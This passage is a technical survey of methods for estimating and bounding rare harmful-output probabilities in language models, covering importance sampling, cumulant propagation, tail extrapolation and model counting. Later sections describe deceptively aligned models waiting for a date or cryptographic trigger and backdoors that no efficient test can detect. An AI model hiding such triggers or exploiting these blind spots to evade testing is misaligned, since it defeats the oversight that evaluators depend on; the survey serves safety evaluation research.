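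The obvious way to get an exact failure is to run the original model until it fails, which takes about 1/p attempts. In a test with TinyStories-33M and a toxicity classifier, this could take hundreds of thousands of stories. At p = 10⁻⁹ it would take about a billion answers, which would already be enough to estimate p roughly by plain sampling. The upper bound therefore takes the most computation when failures are rarest, which is when a tester needs it most.

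Where exact samples were available, the bounds worked well. Sampling from the original model without copying generally found no story that was toxic enough. With copying, the upper and lower bounds eventually met. When Zhao and colleagues also used the twist function to choose tokens, the bounds became tight with populations that were orders of magnitude smaller, and copying no longer made a difference.

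### A comparison at equal budgets

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches with a form of splitting in which the original model writes every token. Suppose the method starts 1,000 answers, each with weight 0.001. After some tokens it sorts them into groups, and three end up in a group that looks likely to become harmful. The method might turn these three into 100 copies with weight 0.00003 each and keep fewer answers in the larger groups. Every group keeps its total weight, so the final estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups. The copies diverge as the model adds random tokens, so this form of splitting needs no Markov chain.

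The best versions group answers by the model's internal activations at first, then by the judge's score once there is enough text to judge. Each method had five runs of 1,024 samples on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how far the average estimate was from a reference probability based on 10,000 plain samples. The last column uses that reference probability to calculate the standard error plain sampling would have with the same total budget.

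| Reference probability | Angell and colleagues' method | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble | Plain sampling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 31% | 54% | 14% | 9% |
| 3.8% | 44% | 79% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.25% | 129% | 100% | 26% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble had the smallest errors of the three methods Liu and colleagues tested, but plain sampling would probably have done about as well or better, because these events are too common to need a special method. The third reference value has a standard error of about 20%.

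The result for Angell and colleagues' method probably reflects poor tuning more than a weakness of importance sampling in general. On the first two requests, the proposal produced harmful answers less often than the original model, although its purpose is to produce them more often. A tester can easily detect this problem by comparing the two rates.

Liu and colleagues' experiment is a better test because the event is rarer. They estimated how often TinyStories-33M continues a certain opening with a toxic story, which it did at a rate of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ in a million plain samples. Each run used 14,336 samples. With that many, the estimates from plain sampling had a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The best weighted ensemble reduced this to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which plain sampling would need about twice as many samples to match. Angell and colleagues' method, at 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, and twisted sequential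 Monte Carlo, at 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, both did worse than plain sampling.

The standard deviation is a harsh measure here because a few runs with very large weights can dominate it. Plain sampling would return zero in about 84% of runs, whereas the two older methods did so in 11% to 13%. With 40 runs per method, the average estimates are too noisy to rank the methods. The weighted ensemble also depends on good groups. With groups based on the judge's score alone, it needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy, and with random groups it returned zero in 91% of runs.

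The weighted ensemble has its clearest advantage when the definition of harm changes after the run. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. The two older methods had been within 8% of the original probability, but their estimates for the wider definition were about 60% too low. Their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. The weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 1% to 14%.

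### Known probabilities down to 10⁻⁹

*Iterative Unalignment* provides the best evidence on much rarer outputs. It tested GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, that had reliable reference probabilities.

When the judge returns only yes or no, both Angell and colleagues' method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo need examples of the failure to learn from. Iterative Unalignment instead adjusts the model's weights to increase a smooth score that stands in for the event. A penalty limits how far the new model departs from the original, and the program adjusts the penalty when the effective sample size drops. The adjusted model is then used as the proposal distribution.

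For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is counted. After training, each estimate for GPT-2 took only 128 samples. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of repeated estimates were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the reference on average, or a factor of about 16. That margin is wide, but plain sampling with 128 samples would almost always give an estimate of zero for such events.

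These results are convincing because they can be compared with reference probabilities. A tester looking for rare harmful behavior in a large model would have no such reference, and would also need a smooth substitute that rises for every important way the model can fail.

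## Can a tail be estimated without finding a single failure?

A tail can sometimes be estimated without finding a single failure. For networks with random weights, researchers have estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than plain sampling could measure with the same computation, without running the network on any input. For chatbots, they have tested a thousand prompts or fewer and used the results to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among tens of thousands. Neither approach gives an upper bound, and nobody has shown that either can detect a hidden trigger in a trained language model.

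### Failures that no search will find

Wu and Hilton conclude that importance sampling is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, where developers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model on them. If nobody can find such an input, the estimate will be zero even though the true probability is not.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay by Mark Xu, applies this argument to deceptive alignment, in which a harmful model behaves well during training so it can cause harm later. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A model that is very good at recognizing tests could pass any number of them, but it would still make occasional mistakes, so its failure probability on a broad enough input distribution should be higher than a harmless model's.

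Even a rough estimate could distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one. Catastrophic actions are complicated, and the essay argues that a harmless model would almost never take one by accident. Wu and Hilton add that this requires a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by chance.

Some probabilities are easy to estimate even when failures are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles an input into 256 bits, and nobody has published a practical way to find an input with a given hash. Suppose the judge flags only the hash of 256 zeros. If the function's outputs behave like random bits, p is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

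The estimate's accuracy depends on the length of the inputs. With 512-bit inputs, about 2²⁵⁶ of them should have the flagged hash, give or take 2¹²⁸, so the estimate would be almost exact. With 256-bit inputs, the expected number is one. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) puts the chance that there is at least one at about 63%, so there is about a 37% chance that p is exactly zero, and 2⁻²⁵⁶ is only an average over the values p might have.

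### The presumption of independence

To get the hash estimate, Christiano and colleagues follow the calculation inside SHA-256 step by step and treat the inputs to each operation as independent. Every intermediate bit then comes out as a fair coin flip. They call the underlying rule the presumption of independence: without any information about how X and Y are related, estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

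Number theorists use the same rule. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the rule predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime. For N = 1,000,000 this gives about 5,200 pairs, and the actual number is 8,169. Part of the gap exists because x + 2 is always odd when x is an odd prime, which makes it more likely to be prime. For pairs x and x + 1, the rule also gives about 5,200, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

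An estimate of this kind is not a bound, because there may be a relationship that nobody has noticed. The Alignment Research Center describes a judge that flags an output only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once, each with a probability of 1/100. p is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the 20 are independent, but 1/100 if they always occur together. A tester who knows only the separate probabilities can't prove any upper bound below 1/100.

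When independence does hold, estimating the probability of each condition separately takes far fewer samples than plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need around 10¹⁸ samples to see one failure, while about three million samples give a rough estimate of the three probabilities, which can then be multiplied. Estimating each one to within 10% would take about 300 million samples, and the product would then have a relative standard error of about 17%.

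Logical formulas show how this differs from model counting. A clause with three different variables is true for seven of their eight settings, so if the clauses were independent, a formula with C of them would be true for a share (7/8)^C of assignments. For a three-clause formula in Xu's essay, this gives 67%, and the true share is 62.5%. But if a formula has eight clauses about the same three variables, and each clause rules out a different setting, no assignment satisfies it. The independence estimate is still 34%, while a SAT solver would immediately prove that the count is zero. More refined methods do better on typical formulas, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports some that compete with sampling on random formulas of this type.

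A neural network that repeats a calculation can cause the same kind of error. Xu's essay describes a network whose first layer passes on x along with h(x), a complicated yes-or-no function of x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. A tester who models one layer at a time would treat the two answers as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance that the network outputs 1.

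Christiano and colleagues want a general program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A new argument, such as "one of these numbers is even", would change the guess. They list six properties that such a program should have and know of none that has them all. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, a 2024 follow-up to their work, proposes that the estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. Even a good estimator could become less accurate after receiving a valid argument. Its probabilities also don't account for the risk that it overlooked a relationship, so they can't serve as confidence levels.

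### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation applies the presumption of independence to a neural network while tracking the most important dependencies. Christiano and colleagues introduced the idea, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turned it into an algorithm that can beat sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a function such as ReLU to each sum. A layer's width, n, is the number of neurons in it. The study uses random weights and independent standard normal inputs.

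Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X. The second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance, which measures how X and Y vary together, and κ(X, X) is the variance. The third-order cumulant is whatever remains of the average of XYZ after the lower orders:

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

For bell curves, all cumulants above the second order are zero. A cumulant is also zero if its variables split into two independent groups, so setting unknown cumulants to zero is a form of the presumption of independence.

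That presumption can fail even when every covariance is zero. Let a and b be fair coin flips, and let c be 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, so a calculation that stops at the second order gives 1/8 as the chance that all three are 1. The true chance is zero, which we get by adding the third-order cumulant, −1/8.

The algorithm works through the network as follows:

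1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Calculate the cumulants of each neuron's weighted sum. These follow exactly from the cumulants of the terms.
3. Approximate the activation function by the first few terms of a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit bell curves, and use them to calculate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
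4. Repeat the second and third steps for every layer, then report the mean of the final output.

For a small example of the third step, suppose one neuron receives x₁ and another receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both sums have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, the covariance is

0.25 · 0.6 + 0.0796 · 0.6² + 0.0066 · 0.6⁴ + …

One term gives 0.150 and two terms give 0.179, while the exact value is 0.180. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so a few terms are even more accurate. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink like this, so Wu and colleagues handle the variance terms separately. When they left out this correction and a smaller one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

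Plain sampling takes about Nn² operations to run N samples through a network of width n with a fixed number of layers. Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their algorithm reaches the same accuracy in about Nn operations, ignoring constant factors. The result holds on average over random weights, assuming polynomial activation functions and an N that is at least proportional to n² and at most some fixed power of n. These constant factors grow with depth. In tests at width 256 with eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

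To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. The first three layers used ReLU, and the last used a function that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean of the final output is a probability. The algorithm tracked cumulants up to the third order and used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 plain samples. That many samples can't measure probabilities much below 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. Plain sampling with 5,695 draws would return zero about 99% of the time at those probabilities, and would need about six million draws to reach 30% error. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

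These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm often runs slower than sampling because no serious attempt was made to optimize it for hardware.

### Random weights and trained weights

The guarantees apply to random networks, but training makes weights far from random. According to the Alignment Research Center, particular high-order cumulants can become important in a trained network, and the algorithm would set these to zero. Tracking all cumulants is infeasible because their number grows roughly as n^K with the order K.

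It proposes giving the algorithm "advice" about which high-order cumulants to track, and updating it at every training step. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, selected by training, plus a random part. They expect that finding the structured part will require a record of the training process. The method must also work for input distributions that developers know only through examples, such as real prompts.

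*Competing with sampling* states the broader hope as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, roughly, every network has an explanation, about as long as the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation could be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

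Without a good explanation, an estimate of this type can be far too low. Suppose a network fails on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would suggest that the network nearly always fails. The Alignment Research Center wants its estimator to reason only from the network's structure, so if its structural argument suggests an average of zero, the estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, which counts the known failures without inferring anything from them about the other inputs.

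If the method worked on trained networks, developers could also use it to prevent failures, by training a model to lower the estimated probability without ever having seen a failure. Wu and Hilton point out that doing the same with importance sampling is essentially adversarial training, which needs examples of failures. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

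### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values, offers a way to extrapolate without using the network's weights. According to its central theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum approaches a limiting distribution as the number of values grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses one of these, the Gumbel family, to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be after a model's release.

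They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the same quantity as Angell and colleagues' query risk. They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ follows a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they extend the line to the score that a share of 1/n should exceed.

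The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line gives p = 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% and p = 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and should fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast for the worst prompt is therefore 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, among 100,000.

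Jones and colleagues tested this by asking four Anthropic models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using automatically written prompts. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

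The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a distribution to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

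In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt's probability of producing such an answer would exceed 50%.

The largest extrapolation in the main tests was by a factor of 900. Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to one day of 2.6 billion messages means a factor of 2.6 million, which is more than twice as far on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range, but they didn't test it.

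Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any answer the judge considers harmful. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a query risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from about 2,300 of their 7,725 paraphrased requests and used it to forecast the worst risks among the other 5,400. For example, if five of the 2,300 exceed τ, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will too. The forecasts agreed well with the results.

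This is much easier than Jones and colleagues' extrapolation. The new set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and because the split was random, paraphrases of the same request probably ended up in both. The researchers also used importance sampling to measure the risks in the new set, so the comparison can't reveal errors in those estimates.

Angell and colleagues use the observed shares directly instead of fitting a tail, so their forecast is zero for every n when τ is above the highest observed risk. That zero is weak evidence, because by the rule of three, the true share could still be 0.13% if none of 2,300 prompts exceeds τ. At that share, at least one of 5,400 new prompts would almost certainly exceed τ.

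### A trigger that leaves no trace

A fitted tail describes only the kinds of prompts that were in the test. Suppose the earlier example also includes a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million and always produces a harmful answer. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 test prompts contains it, in which case the ten highest scores and the fitted line don't change. The line still forecasts a failure probability of about 6.5% for the worst of a million prompts, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them contains the phrase and is certain to fail.

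This doesn't contradict extreme value theory, which describes what happens once samples are large enough to include the rarest kinds of prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They suggest testing how well the line fits and continuing to update the forecast after release. Testing the fit can't reveal a group of prompts with no members in the sample. Monitoring after release helps with risks that build up gradually, but the first sign of this phrase would be the harmful answer itself. Jones and colleagues also note that searching directly for failures has its own blind spots, so the two approaches could complement each other.

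Analyzing the weights could in principle do better, because the trigger has to be somewhere in the network. Suppose a neuron counts how many bits of the input match a 40-bit password, and the network fails when the count exceeds 39.5. Plain sampling would need about a trillion random inputs to find one failure. We can calculate from the weights alone that the count has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The threshold is 6.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a bell curve gives a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This estimate is nearly 400 times too high, but it shows that the network can fail.

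In this case a tester could also read the password from the weights. If the network instead compares the SHA-256 hash of the input with a stored value, recovering the password may be infeasible, while the chance that a random input matches is still easy to estimate, at about 2⁻²⁵⁶. But that estimate doesn't measure how often someone who knows the password will use it. The Alignment Research Center recognizes that a deceptive model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. Testers who can't produce the solution would give it almost no probability in their input distribution. To avoid this, they would need to understand future inputs as well as the model does.

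Studying a network's weights may also fail to reveal a hidden trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals, in practice, nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone hid a trigger in a network this way, studying the finished weights would be no better than black-box testing, which cannot rule out such a trigger. The center therefore plans to follow the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms, but it doesn't yet fully understand how to do this for even one nontrivial example.

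## Which guarantees survive on large networks, and which break?

Lower bounds on the failure probability survive on networks of any size, because testers can run the network to confirm each failure they find. The only upper bounds that survive on large networks are the weak ones that plain sampling already gives. A tighter upper bound has to account for all the inputs nobody tried, and no known method can do that for a large language model.

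### A formula with trillions of clauses

The variance bound holds for large networks because random hashing doesn't depend on the network. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ is a string of 17,000 bits, and random XORs spread such strings over cells as evenly as they spread 100-bit strings. The bound also holds if the prompt is fixed and the output varies, since the tester can hash the random bits that the software uses to pick tokens. These bits are fair coin flips, so the count doesn't need weights.

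But ApproxMC also has to list every failure in a cell, which requires a formula and a solver that can handle it. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) describes current approximate counters as still relying on a satisfiability solver for this step.

There seems to be no published estimate of how large the formula for a language model would be, but we can estimate it roughly for a model with 7 billion weights, assuming that weights and activations are 8-bit integers. For each token, the model multiplies nearly every weight by an activation once and adds the result to a running total.

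The basic circuit for this arithmetic is the full adder, which adds three bits and takes 14 clauses to describe. An 8-bit weight contains four ones on average, so multiplying by it means adding up four shifted copies of the activation, which takes about 30 full adders. Adding the product to the running total takes about 24 more. That makes roughly 750 clauses per weight, and

7 × 10⁹ × 750 ≈ 5 × 10¹² clauses

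for one token. With 4-bit weights the total is about 3 × 10¹². With 16-bit floating-point numbers, which the circuit must also align and round, it is probably 10¹³ or more. The calculation leaves out attention between tokens and the activation functions, which add comparatively little when the prompt is short.

This formula has about 7.6 × 10¹¹ variables and would take about 150 terabytes to store. The counters in Meel's 2017 thesis could handle up to a million variables. A 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer would make the formula 1,500 times larger, and the formula would also have to describe the judge.

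A more compact format would help with size. Extending the thresholds that Yang and colleagues use for binarized neurons to 8-bit arithmetic would mean the model needed only about 1.4 million weighted sums per token, each with some 5,000 terms. But the solver would still have to work backwards through dozens of layers. Yang and colleagues' counter produced fully certified answers for 86% of its test problems, which involved small binarized networks. The largest network in Baluta and colleagues' experiments had 51,410 parameters, and the model in this example has more than 100,000 times as many.

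### Sampling inside a cell

Without a solver, a tester could still draw random inputs from a cell, because XORs are linear equations and elimination solves them quickly. But this gains nothing. Each input lands in the cell with probability 2⁻ᵐ whether or not it leads to failure, so the expected numbers of failures and of inputs shrink by the same factor:

(|S| / 2ᵐ) / (2ⁿ / 2ᵐ) = |S| / 2ⁿ = p.

In the example with 100 input bits and 2⁷⁰ failing inputs, a cell with 64 XORs contains 2³⁶ inputs, of which 64 fail on average. That is about one in a billion, the same fraction as in the whole space.

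Hashing doesn't reduce the variance either. Because the hashing is pairwise independent, two distinct inputs drawn from a random cell are distributed like two distinct inputs drawn from the whole space. The failure rate among N distinct draws from the cell therefore has practically the same standard error as the rate among N ordinary draws.

### Searching without proof

A tester might replace the solver with a heuristic search, such as the gradient-guided searches that find prompts that defeat safety training. The lower bound from satisfiable trials still holds, because it relies only on failures the search found.

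The method doesn't require XORs. *Probabilistic Model Counting with Short XORs* (2017) points out that any random region will do if every input has the same chance of being in it. The tester can set some of the bits to random values and search over the rest. If each region contains 2ᶠ inputs and t independent searches all succeed, the same argument as for XORs shows that p is at least 2^(−f−1) with confidence 1 − 2⁻ᵗ.

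For a language model, the tester could fill 998 places of a 1,000-token input with random tokens, then search for a pair of tokens in the other two places that makes the model fail. Two tokens are 34 bits, so five successes in five attempts would show with 97% confidence that p is at least 2⁻³⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. This bound is for inputs of uniformly random tokens, which are mostly gibberish, and the method is useful only if the search takes far fewer than 2³⁴ model runs.

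Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2007), in *From Sampling to Model Counting*, had already done this for logical formulas, converting samples from a local search with no guarantees into guaranteed bounds on the count.

An unsuccessful search doesn't support an upper bound, because it may have missed failures in the region. To use the result, the tester would have to know how often the search misses. Ermon and colleagues proved a related guarantee for WISH, their weighted counter. If every input the search finds has at least 1/L times the weight of the best one, the final estimate is within a factor of 16L of the true value. But if the search misses the only failure in a cell, it returns zero for a positive weight, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any finite L.

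### Unbiased, but with what variance?

Importance sampling is unbiased on a network of any size if the proposal can produce every failure the original model can and the tester can compute the weights. A tester who sees the answers but not their token probabilities generally can't compute the weights.

Angell and colleagues show how to extend their method to longer interactions. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the weight must cover both, even if the judge reads only the answer. In a conversation with several turns, the weight is the product of the weights of the model's turns. The probabilities of the user's messages cancel because the same user or simulator responds to both models. If a simulator plays the user, the estimate is unbiased for simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones.

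The variance is a much bigger problem. In the rough model from the section on fixed prompts, where token ratios vary by about 10%, a 1,000-token answer needed 4.4 million draws to reach a 10% relative error. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same formula gives about 5 × 10⁴⁵ draws. Switching to the original model after the first few tokens avoids this growth, but doesn't suit every kind of failure.

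The estimate is also unbiased only for the probability of behavior that the judge flags. Angell and colleagues note that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behavior that the judge doesn't recognize.

### A lower bound from Markov's inequality

An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and its average is p. By Markov's inequality, it therefore exceeds 20p at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, those large values alone would push the average above p. It follows that, with 95% confidence,

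p ≥ p̂ / 20.

An estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ shows that p is at least 2 × 10⁻⁸. This bound holds regardless of the variance, the proposal's quality or the size of the network.

Gogate and Dechter, in *Sampling-based Lower Bounds for Counting Queries*, computed lower bounds on counts instead of estimating them, because estimating counts with a small relative error is NP-hard. They found that the simplest version of this approach often gives poor bounds and proposed several improvements.

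Splitting the draws into batches can give a tighter bound. Suppose five batches of equal size give estimates of 2.5, 3.1, 3.9, 4.6 and 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, which average 4 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that all five exceed 1.82p is at most 1/1.82⁵, or 5%. Dividing the smallest estimate by 1.82 therefore gives a lower bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, about seven times higher than before. Using more batches brings the divisor closer to 1 but also tends to lower the smallest estimate.

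The tester must choose the proposal and the number of batches before making the draws. Choosing the highest of several estimates also requires a correction. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues' highest estimate for Phi-4 over 25 paraphrases was 1.5 × 10⁻³. To keep 95% confidence, that estimate has to be divided by 25 × 20 = 500, so the model's risk on that paraphrase is at least 3 × 10⁻⁶. For the original wording, the estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻¹². The same inequality, with a divisor of 20, shows only that the risk is at least 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, and it could be far higher.

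Li and colleagues warn that one-sided guarantees from sampling can be arbitrarily loose. In the bell-curve example with a second failure region below −5, the estimate was about 290 times too low. Dividing it by 20 gives a valid lower bound, but one almost 6,000 times smaller than the true probability.

### Why an upper bound doesn't follow

Draws from a proposal contain almost no information about failures that the proposal avoids. A defensive mixture limits this problem by taking a share α of the answers from the original model. Every draw then has a chance of at least αp of being a failure, so the probability of seeing none in n draws is at most (1 − αp)ⁿ. By the same calculation as for the rule of three, a run without failures shows with 95% confidence that

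p ≤ 3 / (αn), approximately.

With 500 draws and α = 0.5, the upper bound is 0.012. Plain sampling with as many draws would give 0.006, because all of its draws come from the original model. The mixture may estimate a probability of 10⁻⁴ well from 500 draws, but it can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. To show that p is below 10⁻⁹, it would need about six billion draws.

Even this bound requires the tester to choose between the models once per answer. If the tester mixes them at every token instead, the guaranteed chance of a failure is only αᴸp for an answer of L tokens. With α = 0.5 and 100 tokens, the upper bound on p would be far above 1.

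### What queries alone can't do

If a tester sees only inputs and outputs, a simple proof shows that no way of choosing inputs avoids these limits on every model.

Suppose that someone picks the failures at random, so that each input is a failure with probability p, and that the model behaves like a harmless one on all other inputs. The tester may make n queries and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. Until a query hits a failure, all the answers are the same as those of the harmless model. Up to that point, the tester therefore makes the same queries, x₁, …, xₙ, that they would have made to the harmless model. This list doesn't depend on where the failures are, so each query on it is a failure with probability p. The chance that at least one of them is a failure is at most the sum of these probabilities:

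Pr[the tester finds a failure] ≤ np.

With a million queries and p = 10⁻⁹, the chance of finding a failure is at most 0.1%. A 95% chance requires at least 950 million queries. Plain sampling takes about three billion, so on models of this kind no strategy can reduce the number of queries by more than a factor of about three.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves the same bound with a random set in which any n inputs are independent, and states that pairwise independence would not be enough. In fact, this bound requires no independence at all, because the argument only concerns the tester's behavior up to the first failure.

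The limit is more serious when failures are rarer in testing than in use. Suppose a trigger occurs in one test input in a million but in 1% of real inputs, and always causes harm. After 100,000 random tests, the results for this model and for a harmless one are nearly always identical. By Srivastava's theorem, any estimate of the harm rate in use has an average error of at least 0.23 percentage points for one of the two models, which is large when the true rates are 1% and zero.

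Importance sampling and splitting do far better than this in many of the earlier examples because failures there aren't scattered at random. In the bell-curve example, every step toward 6 brings the input closer to failing, so a tester can follow that trend. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testing can help on models that aren't worst cases.

### What access to the weights can't guarantee

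The black-box argument fails if the tester can read the weights, because the weights determine the list of failures. The obstacle is then the computation needed to extract that list.

Estimating a count to within a small relative error requires distinguishing zero from nonzero, which for logical formulas means deciding satisfiability. Since binarized networks can represent any such formula, Baluta and colleagues conclude that no efficient randomized method can estimate every binarized network's count this accurately unless NP = RP, which would mean that satisfiability has a fast randomized algorithm.

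It might seem that the difficulty is only in telling zero from almost zero. But the problem is just as hard when everyone knows a failing input and accepts an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Take any formula F, add one bit y and 40 further bits, and build a network that fails in two cases:

- y is 1 and F is true, whatever the 40 bits are.
- y is 0 and all the other bits are 0.

The second case is a single known failure. If F has no solutions, that failure is the only one. If F has even one solution, there are more than 2⁴⁰ failures, or about a trillion. An estimate within a factor of 1,000 is therefore enough to decide whether F is satisfiable.

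These results describe how the required time grows as inputs get longer and p gets smaller, so they don't apply to a fixed threshold. They rule out an efficient method that keeps its relative accuracy on every network, however small p becomes. Plain sampling can still certify that p is below 10⁻⁹ with about three billion runs without a failure, and that number is the same for every network.

Partial access to a network's internals doesn't remove the limits either. Srivastava analyzes a probe, a classifier that uses a model's internals to detect when a hidden trigger is active, and assumes that the tester knows its error rates. To estimate the risk to within 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, his theorem requires about 10¹⁴ samples from real use, even with a perfect probe. Much of that number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for the low variance of a rare event, so a tighter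 analysis would require fewer samples. But the guarantee would still bound only additive error, and it would still depend on samples from the distribution the tester is worried about.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone with a secret key can trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such behaviors can be undetectable in a precise sense.

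Their first theorem covers every training procedure for a classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which it differs from the original classifier. The backdoor responds to a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can create.

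This construction leaves the signature check undisguised in the classifier's weights, so an inspector might notice it and, as in the SHA-256 example, estimate how many inputs pass the check without finding one that does.

The second theorem removes that possibility for networks with a single hidden layer, random weights in that layer, and cosine activations. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient inspector can tell such a network with a backdoor from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. To plant the backdoor, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, under a different assumption.

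The theorems allow a tail estimate close to zero to be correct under the stated input distribution D, even for a network with an undetectable backdoor. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare under D, since otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. But the failure probability can still be close to 1 when the holder of the key chooses the inputs. No efficient method can detect this risk, because a method whose results differed noticeably between clean and backdoored networks would detect the backdoor.

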